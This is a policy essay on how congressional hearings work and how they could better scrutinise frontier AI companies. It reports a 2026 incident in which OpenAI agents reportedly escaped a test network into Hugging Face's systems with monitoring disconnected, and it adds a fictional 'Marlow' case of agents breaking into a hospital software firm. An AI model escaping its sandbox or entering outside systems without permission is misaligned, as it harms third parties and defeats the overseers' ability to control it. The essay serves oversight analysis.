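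Nvidia announced one change of its own on November 30, the day before the House interview. It would require data center companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install software that can track the processors for government audits. The congressional inquiry very probably influenced the date. The Chip Security Act would require something similar anyway, so Nvidia was giving up less than it seemed, as Facebook was when it endorsed the Honest Ads Act in 2018.

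### What passes to the next Congress

Democrats won the midterm elections in November, and control changes on January 3, 2027, when the new Congress meets. Bills that have not become law by then expire, which is one reason the chairmen of the two House committees called for export-control legislation before the end of the year. The defense bill is the only legislative vehicle for these measures that is almost certain to pass in time.

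The House Democrats who had to ask Johnson in August for a hearing will be able to call one themselves in the new Congress. Their letter named the subject and asked for the heads of the largest AI companies to testify under oath. According to Reason, Casar said in November that a ban on AI that builds better AI, narrower than the bill he wrote with Sanders, would be a priority for the new Congress. At Huang's hearing, Warren promised to fight in the new Congress for limits on the "unlimited development of artificial intelligence".

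Some Republicans also intend to keep investigating Nvidia. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas plans to push the inquiry even if it implicates Trump, according to a Political Wire headline of December 3. Scott told Huang that the matter would not fade from public attention and said he would demand that Nvidia preserve every document and message related to it. Huang had told the House two days earlier that he routinely deleted his messages, so some records the next investigators request may already be gone.

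## What studies of many hearings find

Famous hearings are a poor sample of all hearings. Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed*, catalogued 74,082 committee hearings from 1960 to 2018, or more than 1,200 a year, and few of them made much news. A hearing often becomes famous because of what came after it, as Pecora's did, so famous hearings usually make hearings in general look more effective than they are. The bias can also run the other way, because people remember some hearings for the witness, as with Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony, and forget dull ones that got an agency to fix its accounts.

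Research on whether Congress investigates the executive branch more under divided government has reached different answers depending on which investigations were counted. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew counted only those that made the front page of the *New York Times* on at least 20 days. He found about as many of them when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency as when the parties split control, and about as many important laws. *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control* (McGrath 2012) reports that two scholars who reused Mayhew's list found that hearings ran longer and got more coverage under divided control, and that two others who counted from a much wider index found more hearings. Mayhew also tallied investigations and laws separately, so his book can't show whether one led to the other.

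Paul Light's 2016 paper for Brookings has a similar limit. It uses Light's list of the 100 most significant investigations of government breakdowns between 1945 and 2012, which can help explain why some prominent investigations did better than others, but not how often an ordinary one works.

### Whether agencies stop doing what Congress complained about

Most of this research is about federal agencies, and much of it uses a distinction that Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz drew in 1984. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress routinely checks agencies' work, looking for problems before anyone complains. In "fire alarm" oversight, it relies on complaints from interest groups and constituents. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members who want to be reelected prefer fire alarms, because the complaints come from people who care about the result. If so, a committee that holds few hearings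 may not be neglecting its job. Nearly all the big technology hearings since 2018 came in response to an alarm of this kind, whether a newspaper story, a whistleblower or a break-in.

The theory assumes that a hearing helps correct the problem that prompted it. Feinstein (2018) tested this in *Congress in the Administrative State*. He collected 14,431 alleged failings by federal agencies between 1991 and 2012 from inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, and editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. He checked whether a committee held a hearing on each subject within a year, and whether the same kind of complaint about the same agency came up again in the year after that.

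Committees don't choose their subjects at random, so Feinstein matched each of the 5,202 failings that got a hearing with a similar one that did not. He matched them on eleven characteristics, including subject, press attention and the political distance between the agency and the committee. Failings recurred 33.3 percent of the time with a hearing and 40.9 percent of the time without one. That is a relative reduction of 18.5 percent, or about 47 fewer repeated failings a year.

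One of his examples shows how much results can vary around an average. After defective Firestone tires killed more than a hundred people, Congress ordered the auto safety regulator in 2000 to build a system for spotting defects and to require tire-pressure warnings in new cars. The regulator missed both deadlines, and House members criticized it for both at a hearing in February 2002. It finished the first part of the defect system that year. More than two and a half years after the hearing, it was still working on the tire-pressure rule, because a court had thrown out its first attempt.

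Matching can only account for what a researcher can measure, and Feinstein acknowledges that he could not measure, for example, how much a failing mattered to donors. His definition of recurrence is also loose. He sorted complaints into 42 subjects, so an unrelated complaint about an agency's grants could count as a repeat. A problem that continued would also count as solved if inspectors and editors had tired of reporting it. The cases most like a technology hearing involve the most politically sensitive failings, such as an agency's treatment of the companies it regulates. For those, the estimated reduction was 14.6 percent, but the result was also consistent with no effect.

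*Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) uses a measure that leaves less to interpretation, the share of an agency's payments that auditors judge improper. Improper payments include fraud, mistakes and payments without the right paperwork, and totaled $247 billion in fiscal year 2022. Hearings should be more likely to work on this subject than on most others, because both parties want fewer improper payments and Congress has passed five laws and held scores of hearings about them.

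Using data from 2000 to 2021, Ban and Hill compared agencies whose officials had testified about improper payments with agencies whose officials had not. After a hearing, the rate of improper payments fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year for agencies and 0.17 points a year for individual programs. This is slow progress, given that the average rate in 2021 was 5.9 percent. A cut of 0.2 points at the main federal highway program would save $99 million and leave about $598 million in improper payments.

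The size of the effect depends a good deal on the statistical model. When Ban and Hill looked for a single lasting drop instead of a gradual decline, they estimated it at 1.5 points, which is not small. When they used a method that avoids comparing agencies with others that had already had a hearing, they found no substantial effect. Longer hearings did not clearly do better than short ones. New laws and executive orders did not clearly do better than hearings either, so the weak results may reflect the difficulty of the problem as much as the hearings themselves. However, a committee's chief oversight counsel told Ban and Hill that yelling at an agency "actually does matter", because officials need to know that someone is watching.

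In Britain, Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London followed the recommendations that seven House of Commons select committees made between 1997 and 2010. The government accepted about 40 percent of them. Many were minor, and ministers may have accepted some because they already planned to do the same. A similar figure would be hard to calculate for Congress because most congressional hearings end without formal recommendations, whereas British committees publish them and expect the government to reply.

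### When committees investigate, and what it costs a president

McGrath studied when committees hold oversight hearings, which is easier to measure than whether the hearings work. He compared the number of days each committee spent on oversight hearings from 1947 to 2006 with the distance between its politics and the president's. When the president's opponents controlled a House committee, doubling that distance raised the expected number of hearing days from 25 to 39 a year. When the president's own party controlled the committee, greater distance did not lead to more hearings. McGrath had to use the president's views as a stand-in for each agency's, a crude measure because some agencies are much more independent than others.

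MacDonald and McGrath (2016), in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, found that committees also investigate when a new president comes from their own party, using the opportunity to revisit policies made under the previous president. Both findings suggest that the number of hearings depends on who holds power as well as on how much has gone wrong. Jim Jordan's subpoenas to the platforms, which began within weeks of Republicans taking the House in 2023, fit that pattern.

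In *Investigating the President*, Kriner and Schickler (2014) studied how public opinion responded to 3,507 hearings on alleged misconduct in the executive branch between 1953 and 2006. Twenty days of such hearings in a month, compared with none, lowered the president's approval rating by about 2.5 points. Another 9,761 more routine oversight hearings that did not explicitly allege misconduct had no effect. Kriner and Schickler included investigations that the press ignored because counting only the famous ones would have exaggerated the damage.

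Unpopular presidents also attract more investigations, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Kriner and Schickler dealt with this by using the number of days Congress was in session to predict how much it investigated. That works only if a busy Congress does not hurt the president in other ways. It might do so, because members in Washington can also block the president's bills.

Their experiment is more convincing. In April 2011 they showed 1,167 adults versions of an invented news story about new limits on greenhouse gases. Some read that a Democratic-led Senate committee was investigating whether President Obama's administration had abused its powers. Obama's approval was 8 points lower in this group than among people who read no accusation. When the investigating committee was Republican, the difference was 5.5 points, which was only borderline significant. When the same accusation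 came from "some political observers", approval hardly changed.

The participants were mostly young volunteers from an online work site. They answered right after reading, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Still, an accusation did more damage when a committee's name was attached to it. Kriner and Schickler did not test accusations against companies, but something similar may have happened when senators took up Frances Haugen's documents, which newspaper readers had already seen.

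### What members gain from grandstanding

Kriner and Schickler's results give a president's opponents a reason to hold hearings, and individual members have reasons of their own. *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (Park 2023) examined about a million statements from 12,821 House hearings between 1997 and 2016. Park counted a statement as grandstanding if the member praised or denounced someone, took a position on subjective grounds, or asked a question meant to embarrass a witness. For each pair of sample paragraphs, paid workers chose the one that sounded more like grandstanding. Park then trained software on their choices and used it to score every statement from 0 to 100.

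Members who grandstanded more than usual in one two-year term tended to do better at the next election. An increase of ten points on the scale was associated with 0.7 percentage points more of the vote. But in 72 percent of cases, a member's average moved by 4.3 points or less from one term to the next, which corresponds to at most 0.3 percentage points of the vote. Park calls her findings correlational because something else, such as a hard-fought campaign, could have affected both the speeches and the vote.

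Skill at passing bills made no clear difference to the vote, but moving from the bottom to the top of a standard measure of lawmaking was associated with about $590,000 more per term from political action committees, the groups through which companies, unions and other organizations give money. Those donors did not respond to grandstanding. Park worries that members can therefore use speeches to please voters while passing laws that please donors.

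The link between grandstanding and votes was strongest at hearings where many members spoke, and negative where the fewest did. Napolio and Rezaee (2023) found that members take part in only about a quarter of their committees' hearings on average, but almost a hundred attended Zuckerberg's testimony in 2018. Members therefore have the most to gain from grandstanding at hearings with famous chief executives, where careful questioning would be most useful.

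Other evidence suggests that the benefits of grandstanding are limited. In *Republican lawmakers lead the trend of using insults to chase media attention*, Dolan (2026) describes a *PNAS Nexus* study which found that politicians who often use personal insults get far more press but do no better at winning elections or passing laws. Insults are only one kind of grandstanding, though, and the study was not specifically about hearings.

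Park (2021), in *When Do Politicians Grandstand*, argued that members turn to speeches when they have little power to legislate. The subject of the hearing also matters. Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024), in *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, sorted a sample of hearings into those about a problem, those about a proposed solution such as a bill, and those about how an existing policy was working. Hearings about problems scored 0.65 points higher for grandstanding than hearings about solutions, and 1.4 points higher than hearings about existing policies. These gaps are small, but Lewallen, Theriault and Bryan Jones reported in 2016 that committees were moving away from hearings about solutions, a shift that would tend to produce more speeches.

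Lewallen and colleagues applied their findings to the January 2024 hearing with five technology chief executives. The hearing matched two of them, since it was about a problem and the moments that got the most coverage came from Republicans, who were then in the minority. It did not match another finding, that science and technology hearings had the lowest average grandstanding scores of any subject. But their sample ended in 2016, before the heads of the largest platforms became regular witnesses.

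Jerrold Nadler's questions about the Instagram emails in 2020 were meant to embarrass Zuckerberg, but they also established facts. Under Park's definition, a score based only on a statement's words may not distinguish such questions from abuse.

### Who gets to testify

A chair's choice of witnesses affects what the rest of the committee can learn. *Hearings on the Hill* (Ban, Park and You, 2025) uses evidence on more than 755,000 witnesses to argue that partisanship and close competition for control of government shape the information Congress collects. This gives party leaders and interest groups openings to decide what members hear.

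Ban and colleagues have since begun to study whether members listen to witnesses, which a witness list can't show. Ban, Park and You's *Scientists in Congress*, presented in 2026, compares how members question experts from universities and think tanks, distinguishing grandstanding from serious engagement with the evidence. The difference matters for hearings on AI. In 2023 Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, testified alongside Sam Altman, but senators could benefit from his presence only if they asked him about what Altman had left out.

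### How far the findings apply to companies

None of these studies follows a company after its chief executive testifies. *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*, a Brookings study, counts only congressional inquiries into the federal government, not those into private companies. One possible way to measure a hearing's effect on a company is an event study, which compares a stock's movement on a given day with its expected movement given the rest of the market. Facebook's shares rose about 4.5 percent on the first day of Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony, when the market was also up. Investors were apparently relieved, but one stock's movement on one day can't show how hearings usually affect a company's share price.

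Agencies have more reason than companies to do what a committee wants, because Congress sets most of their budgets every year and can rewrite their powers. Feinstein found that committees were more likely to hold a hearing when their views were close to those of the full chamber. His explanation is that an agency has to worry about a hearing only if Congress might follow it with a law. Technology companies have seen many hearings end without a law, so they have less to worry about.

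Agency officials also have to testify repeatedly. Every agency but one in Ban and Hill's study had at least one witness testify to Congress every year. An official who ignores a committee will soon face it again, while a chief executive may not return for years and can often decline to appear.

Companies have directors, customers and investors who may react faster than any agency. Wells Fargo's board and Yahoo each met a demand from members of Congress within about a week. Both demands were narrow, and anyone could see whether the company had met them.

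Feinstein could tell whether an agency's failings recurred because inspectors general and government auditors kept checking. Most companies have no equivalent, so it is much harder for senators and researchers to check what changed after a hearing, such as whether a company kept a promise to make a product safer. Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they used public documents to score AI companies' voluntary commitments.

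Marvel and McGrath argue in *Congress as manager* that oversight can damage an agency's morale and make its work worse in the long run. Hearings may have similar side effects on companies. Meta's tighter legal control over its research after the 2021 hearings may be an example.

Feinstein's 18.5 percent is therefore probably too high an estimate of how often a hearing alone gets a company to stop doing something. It also does not measure what happens when a regulator, a state or a plaintiff's lawyer uses a committee's findings.

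### Theater and the public record

Feinstein found a difference between failings that got a hearing and failings that did not, even though most of the hearings he studied got little publicity. This suggests that hearings are more than theater. Park's election results do support the claim that members perform for voters, and the small effects Ban and Hill found are at least consistent with the claim that members then lose interest. But a speech can also be part of the pressure, as the oversight counsel who talked about yelling at agencies understood.

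The other view is that a hearing matters because it creates a record that other people can use. Kriner and Schickler's experiment offers some support, since an accusation carried more weight when a committee was involved. But most of the evidence comes from single cases. The Niskanen Center's *Investigating the investigators* describes a Senate inquiry into UNOS, the private nonprofit that ran the national organ transplant system under a government contract. The senators found that its management had led to usable organs being discarded, and recommended opening the system to more contractors. A law that President Biden signed in 2023 adopted many of their recommendations. Like the Backpage investigation, this is a success that people chose to write about, so it can't show how often such records go unused.

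Large studies have hardly tested this view. Selin and Moore (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, point out that most research counts hearings and overlooks Congress's other methods of oversight. Those methods include the document demands and private interviews that produced the best evidence against National City Bank, Goldman Sachs and Backpage. Researchers also tend to stop tracking results too soon. Feinstein followed each complaint for two years. After two years, the 1994 tobacco investigation would have looked like a failure, because the FDA did not issue its rule until August 1996 and Congress did not pass a law until 2009.

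## How hearings on frontier AI could gain force

Committees could make their hearings on frontier AI much stronger without a new law. In *Strengthening Oversight Investigations*, Townsend and Bean (2021) gave a House committee six proposals for better inquiries, none of which needed a statute. Elise Bean had seen many of these methods work during her almost thirty years on Senator Levin's investigations. But the support for them comes mainly from a few successful investigations, and nobody has tested them across a large number of company hearings.

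### Documents before testimony

Pecora, Levin and the House antitrust subcommittee all collected a company's records before questioning its chief executive, but the committees that questioned Zuckerberg in 2018 and Altman in 2023 did not. Records matter even more with AI because the company holds nearly all the evidence. The FDA could buy cigarettes and measure the nicotine, but only OpenAI has complete logs of what its agents did inside its own network in 2026.

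An August letter from House Democrats, published by Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026), did not get OpenAI to release those logs. OpenAI answered a week late. Casar (2026) complained on September 2 that it had released no logs, had not counted how often its models reached the internet without permission, and had not addressed reports that monitoring systems were disconnected in earlier tests. Outside researchers had seen more, but only during six days of supervised access and only for June 26 to July 13. The agents had first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary a month before that period, on May 26. Anthropic also failed to answer most of its questions fully, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026).

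A subpoena would have been harder to answer this way. Companies will object that such records contain trade secrets, but Congress has never had to accept that as a reason for withholding them. Their better objection is that the log of a break-in can serve as instructions for another one. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, so Casar's demand for public release of the logs was probably too broad. A committee can read such material in a secure room and take testimony about it in closed session. Under House rules, no one may then release that testimony unless the committee votes to allow it, with a majority of its members present, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*.

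AI models also change faster than committees work. OpenAI said it had deactivated the prototype involved in the break-in, and by the time of a hearing any company may be able to say that the model no longer exists. A committee should therefore start by asking the company to keep the exact version, so that somebody can rerun the test.

### Sworn interviews and longer questioning

Engineers usually know more than the chief executive about why a test went wrong, but committee staff have to talk to many of them to find the right ones. Jensen Huang's closed interview led the committees to Nvidia's general counsel, who may have been a more useful witness than Huang.

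Closed interviews let a witness rehearse, as Huang's fuller answer to the Senate about Megaspeed suggests. But committees want fuller public answers, and they can ask about any contradiction between the private and public answers. The larger drawback is that the public sees nothing until someone publishes the transcript, which the House committees did within three days.

House rules already offer an alternative to five-minute turns. Since 1997, committees have been able to set aside up to an hour for members or staff lawyers to question a witness, provided the two parties get equal time. Co-Equal (2019), a group that helps Congress with oversight, lists about twenty hearings between 1997 and 2008, mostly on the conduct of government, at which committees used longer questioning. In the 2019 impeachment hearings, each side had 45 minutes for questions at the start. Townsend and Bean think this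 made it easier to establish facts and harder for witnesses to evade questions. By contrast, no House member who questioned Zuckerberg in 2018 could pursue a subject for more than four minutes.

Some witnesses will refuse these terms. Attorney General William Barr skipped a House hearing in May 2019 because staff lawyers would have questioned him for an hour. If an AI executive did the same, the chair would have to decide whether to issue a subpoena. Members who want to make speeches may also resist, but they would keep their turns because the hour is additional. The Levin Center's *Five Proposals to Amend House Rules* (2022) would also let a member give five minutes to a colleague whose questions are drawing out useful answers.

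### Joint inquiries with a bill in hand

If only one party requests documents from a company, the company can wait for the next election. It has less reason to wait if both parties sign the request. Backpage had no sympathetic party to wait for after the Senate voted unanimously against it. Townsend and Bean recommend that both staffs attend the same interviews, agree on a written summary of each one and draft the report together.

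Congress has made a small start on AI. On August 3, 2026, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing on the break-in, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). Ogles belonged to the majority, unlike the Democrats who wrote a week later.

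Joint inquiries are slow, and a senior member who is friendly to the company can make them slower. The two sides don't need to agree on remedies, though, as Ken Buck's response to the House antitrust report showed. A chair who can't get cooperation can still go ahead alone, but the report will be less credible.

The Backpage inquiry also succeeded because the senators had a specific gap in the law to close. Several bills could give AI hearings a similarly specific goal. In July, House members of both parties introduced a bill proposing audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Energy Department collect data on the likelihood of incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, according to Sen. Blumenthal's office. In October, Democrats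 proposed making it easier to sue AI developers and published a framework on "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

A bill can also do more harm than good. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. If Congress overrode the California and New York laws without an equally strong replacement, it could learn less about safety incidents than the states are due to learn now.

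Writing the bill first might lead a committee to look only for evidence that supports it. Portman and McCaskill avoided this by introducing their bill seven months after their report. A committee could still prepare a rough draft and drop it if existing law turned out to be enough, as it did for Microsoft.

### A report and a date for the next hearing

Companies make many promises at hearings, but committees rarely check whether they are kept. Massachusetts had to go to court for details of the app investigation that Zuckerberg promised in 2018. If the chair sets a date for a second hearing before the first one ends, the company has a deadline and the staff has a reason to keep asking. This would give companies some of the scrutiny that auditors give federal agencies.

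Few members would attend a dull second hearing, and the chair might have lost the job by then. But much of the checking can be done in writing, and an outside expert who has agreed to a reporting deadline can still meet it after an election. The published report should list each promise and the record that would prove the company had kept it. The Levin Center also proposes requiring House committees to post all majority and minority reports on their websites, because some past reports disappeared when party control changed.

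### Technical help for committees

Few committees employ anyone who could read an AI company's logs and notice what was missing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the closest thing Congress has to a technical staff. Its science and technology team gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024 and has published 32 technology assessments, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). GAO could explain records, lend specialists to a committee and later check whether companies kept their promises. But its right to demand documents mostly covers federal agencies and federal money, so it could not obtain a private company's logs by itself.

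GAO is also shrinking. Its 2027 budget request would fund 3,210 full-time posts, 10.2 percent fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill still in need of sponsors in July, would make GAO's science and technology team permanent by law.

From 1972 to 1995 Congress also had the Office of Technology Assessment, which drew on more than a hundred scientists, according to CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law that created it, so reviving it would mainly take money. The Levin Center (2022) noted that a House committee on modernizing Congress had recommended doing so. The old office wrote long, careful studies. Studies like these would be more useful for designing a reporting law than for finding out what happened in a test last month.

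For an actual incident, the government's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), would be more useful. It could rerun a failed test on the version the company had preserved. But the center is part of the Commerce Department, and companies work with it voluntarily. They might share less if its findings went straight to a hostile committee.

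Independent evaluators such as METR have the right skills and have already testified, but the company normally decides what they see. METR and Redwood Research also warned that they could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis of OpenAI's logs. More time might have helped them find any errors. A committee could choose the evaluator itself and specify in its demand to the company which period the evaluator will examine, which records it will receive and how long it will have to work.

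Stronger hearings depend on Congress knowing when incidents happen. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but defines them narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A federal rule could cover any unauthorized entry into an outside system, even if no one was hurt. Reports of small incidents would help a committee see whether a company's well-known failure was its first or one of many.

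### Protecting the employees who know

On October 29, 2026, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. The members sent 11 sets of questions, due by November 13. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep the company's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

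The researchers say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety by firing them, and that they never gave its confidential information to outsiders. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). A committee with subpoena power could compare the dismissal files with what the company tells other employees about outside contacts, and question Greenblatt, though it might never recover the messages. The researchers also warned that the firings could have a "chilling" effect on their former colleagues, as Dent reported in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (2026).

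The letter also shows why employees matter to an inquiry. Citing the *New York Times*, the members wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. Casar had asked OpenAI in August whether anyone had warned it, and its reply did not mention the employees' warnings.

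Republican Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced model, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress or managers at the company. An employer could not use a contract or an arbitration clause to remove the protection.

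A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. The bill's burden of proof comes from a law for airline workers. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the firing, and the company then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway.

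Most existing laws protect private employees only when they report something illegal, and many AI dangers break no law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of the Hugging Face break-in. An employee who foresaw it and warned the government might have had no protection. The paper also finds the bill broader than California's law, which protects safety disclosures only if they concern catastrophic risks, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed which employees the California law covers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

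The Senate bill might not have saved the three researchers' jobs. As Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, it does not protect disclosures to the press or watchdog groups, so it would not have protected the researchers for talking to Greenblatt. If they had also raised their concerns with managers, OpenAI would have had to prove that it fired them for something else. Bullock and Arnold defend the limit because a broader law could let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor. The limit is reasonable as long as employees can safely take a warning to Congress and Congress is competent to handle it.

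AIWI and CARMA (2026), two groups that study AI whistleblowing and risk, want to remove the words about a company's failure to respond. Otherwise, an employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. In June, Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defense bill, which had not passed by December 5.

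### One inquiry from start to finish

Suppose that in February 2027 a fictional AI company, Marlow, is testing its agents' hacking skills. The agents leave the test network and spend three days inside the systems of a firm that runs appointment software for hospitals. Marlow discloses this a week later, and a House committee opens an inquiry.

| Date | Step | Precedent for the pace |
|---|---|---|
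| February 19, 2027 | Chair and senior minority member tell Marlow to preserve its records | Backpage kept no original copies of the ads it edited |
| February 26 | Joint document request, due in two weeks | OpenAI took three weeks to answer Casar, and left much out |
| March 15 | Subpoena for whatever is missing | Pecora had National City's records within a month of starting |
| April to August | Interviews and technical review | Levin's staff took 17 months, but on a whole financial crisis |
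| September | Closed session, then public hearing | The House antitrust chiefs testified after 13 months |
| November | Report, followed by markup | The antitrust report came ten weeks after the chiefs testified |
| May 2028 | Follow-up hearing | None: committees seldom set a date |

The preservation letter covers business messages on personal phones and tells Marlow to switch off automatic deletion. Anyone who destroys records after receiving it risks an obstruction charge. The document request that follows is short enough for staff to notice gaps:

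- complete logs of the test, including the models' written reasoning, and the exact versions of the models
- the task the agents received and how Marlow scored it
- every alert, with the name of the person who saw it and what that person did
- the company's safety rating for the model, with its date and author
- warnings from employees or contractors, and messages about the release schedule
- a count of similar incidents over the past year and whom Marlow told about each

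Marlow sends 9,000 pages of policies but withholds the logs, saying they contain working attack methods. The committee subpoenas the logs but agrees to read them at a secure office, with an evaluator it chooses. The logs show that an alert went off 31 hours before anyone stopped the test, but not why it took so long. In a sworn interview, an engineer says that she reported the alert and that her manager told her to let the test finish because the release was two weeks away.

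At the public hearing, a lawyer for each party questions the chief executive for thirty minutes before the members take their turns. Unlike Wyden's question to the tobacco executives in 1994, these are about events and documents, not beliefs:

1. Your system raised an alert at 2:14 a.m. on February 8. When did you first hear of it, and from whom?
2. Who had the authority to stop the test, and why did that person wait until the next morning?
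3. This January message warns that monitoring was off for the new model. What did you do after you read it?
4. How many times in the past year has one of your models entered an outside system? If you don't know, who does?
5. You have promised automatic shutdowns. On what date will they cover every test, and what record would prove it?

The committee's report quotes the engineer and the log. The bill that goes to markup would require developers to report any such log entry to the government within 72 hours. At the follow-up hearing, the evaluator says the automatic shutdown worked in 46 of 50 trials and that one team at Marlow had turned it off. In a letter of its own, the company would probably have mentioned only the new system.

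This timetable assumes that Marlow gives in. A court fight like the one over Backpage's files could add nine months or more and delay the first hearing until the summer of 2028. The Congress elected in 2026 ends in January 2029.

### What stands in the way

The Justice Department may not prosecute an AI executive who defies a subpoena, since the current administration prefers voluntary agreements with the industry. The House could sue instead, but the legal basis for such a suit is uncertain. A House committee should therefore first seek evidence that others will give willingly. Hugging Face has its own record of the attack, former employees can talk to the committee, and California may obtain more of OpenAI's files through its lawsuit.

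From January, a Democratic House will face a Republican president. McGrath's research suggests that such a House will hold more oversight hearings, but Trump can veto any resulting bill. The whistleblower bill has a better chance of becoming law than most because Republicans wrote much of it and because it can be attached to the defense bill.

The industry has also become a large political donor. Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favor light, national rules. The companies are not united, however, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. The money is more likely to affect a markup than a hearing. If Park is right that such donors ignore grandstanding, members can berate an executive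 in public without losing donations, as long as they let the bill die.

Members who worry about China have a reasonable case against making companies wait for permission to release models, but a much weaker case against investigating those companies. Handing over the logs of an old test takes lawyers and a few engineers, and does not slow the next model by much.

### The case against stronger hearings

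Every tool described here would pass to the next chair, who might use it badly. Jim Jordan's document demands burdened misinformation researchers, who had far fewer lawyers than Meta. Townsend and Bean, who want more oversight, warn that a poor investigation can become "a partisan brawl". Equal time and joint staff help, but the majority can usually ignore the minority. The best protection for small targets may be to ask the company first, and ask outsiders only for what it cannot supply.

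Leaks are dangerous when the files describe unpatched software flaws or how to steal a model. A committee can reduce the risk by reading the files on site and taking no copies.

The worry that companies will write less down, as Meta may have done after 2021, is harder to answer. OpenAI briefly let METR and Redwood examine its logs, and members of Congress then quoted the findings against it. The next company may decide not to invite anyone. Compulsory incident reports would take away some of that choice, and committees could treat companies that investigate themselves honestly better than those that don't. Neither would fully solve the problem, because no law can make engineers write down their doubts.

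A vivid incident can also produce a law with bad side effects, as may have happened with FOSTA. OpenAI had lowered its models' guardrails for the hacking tests, so the break-in may be a poor guide to how the models behave in ordinary use. Requiring incident reports is a safer first response than banning a type of model, because a mistaken reporting rule creates needless paperwork but is easier to repeal than a ban.

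Critics of Congress can fairly argue that agencies, courts and states do this work better, and the states' settlement with Meta supports that view. A committee should often let them lead on evidence and penalties. But people can't sue over an incident they don't know about. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, five days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. A company with weaker security might never have noticed the intrusion.
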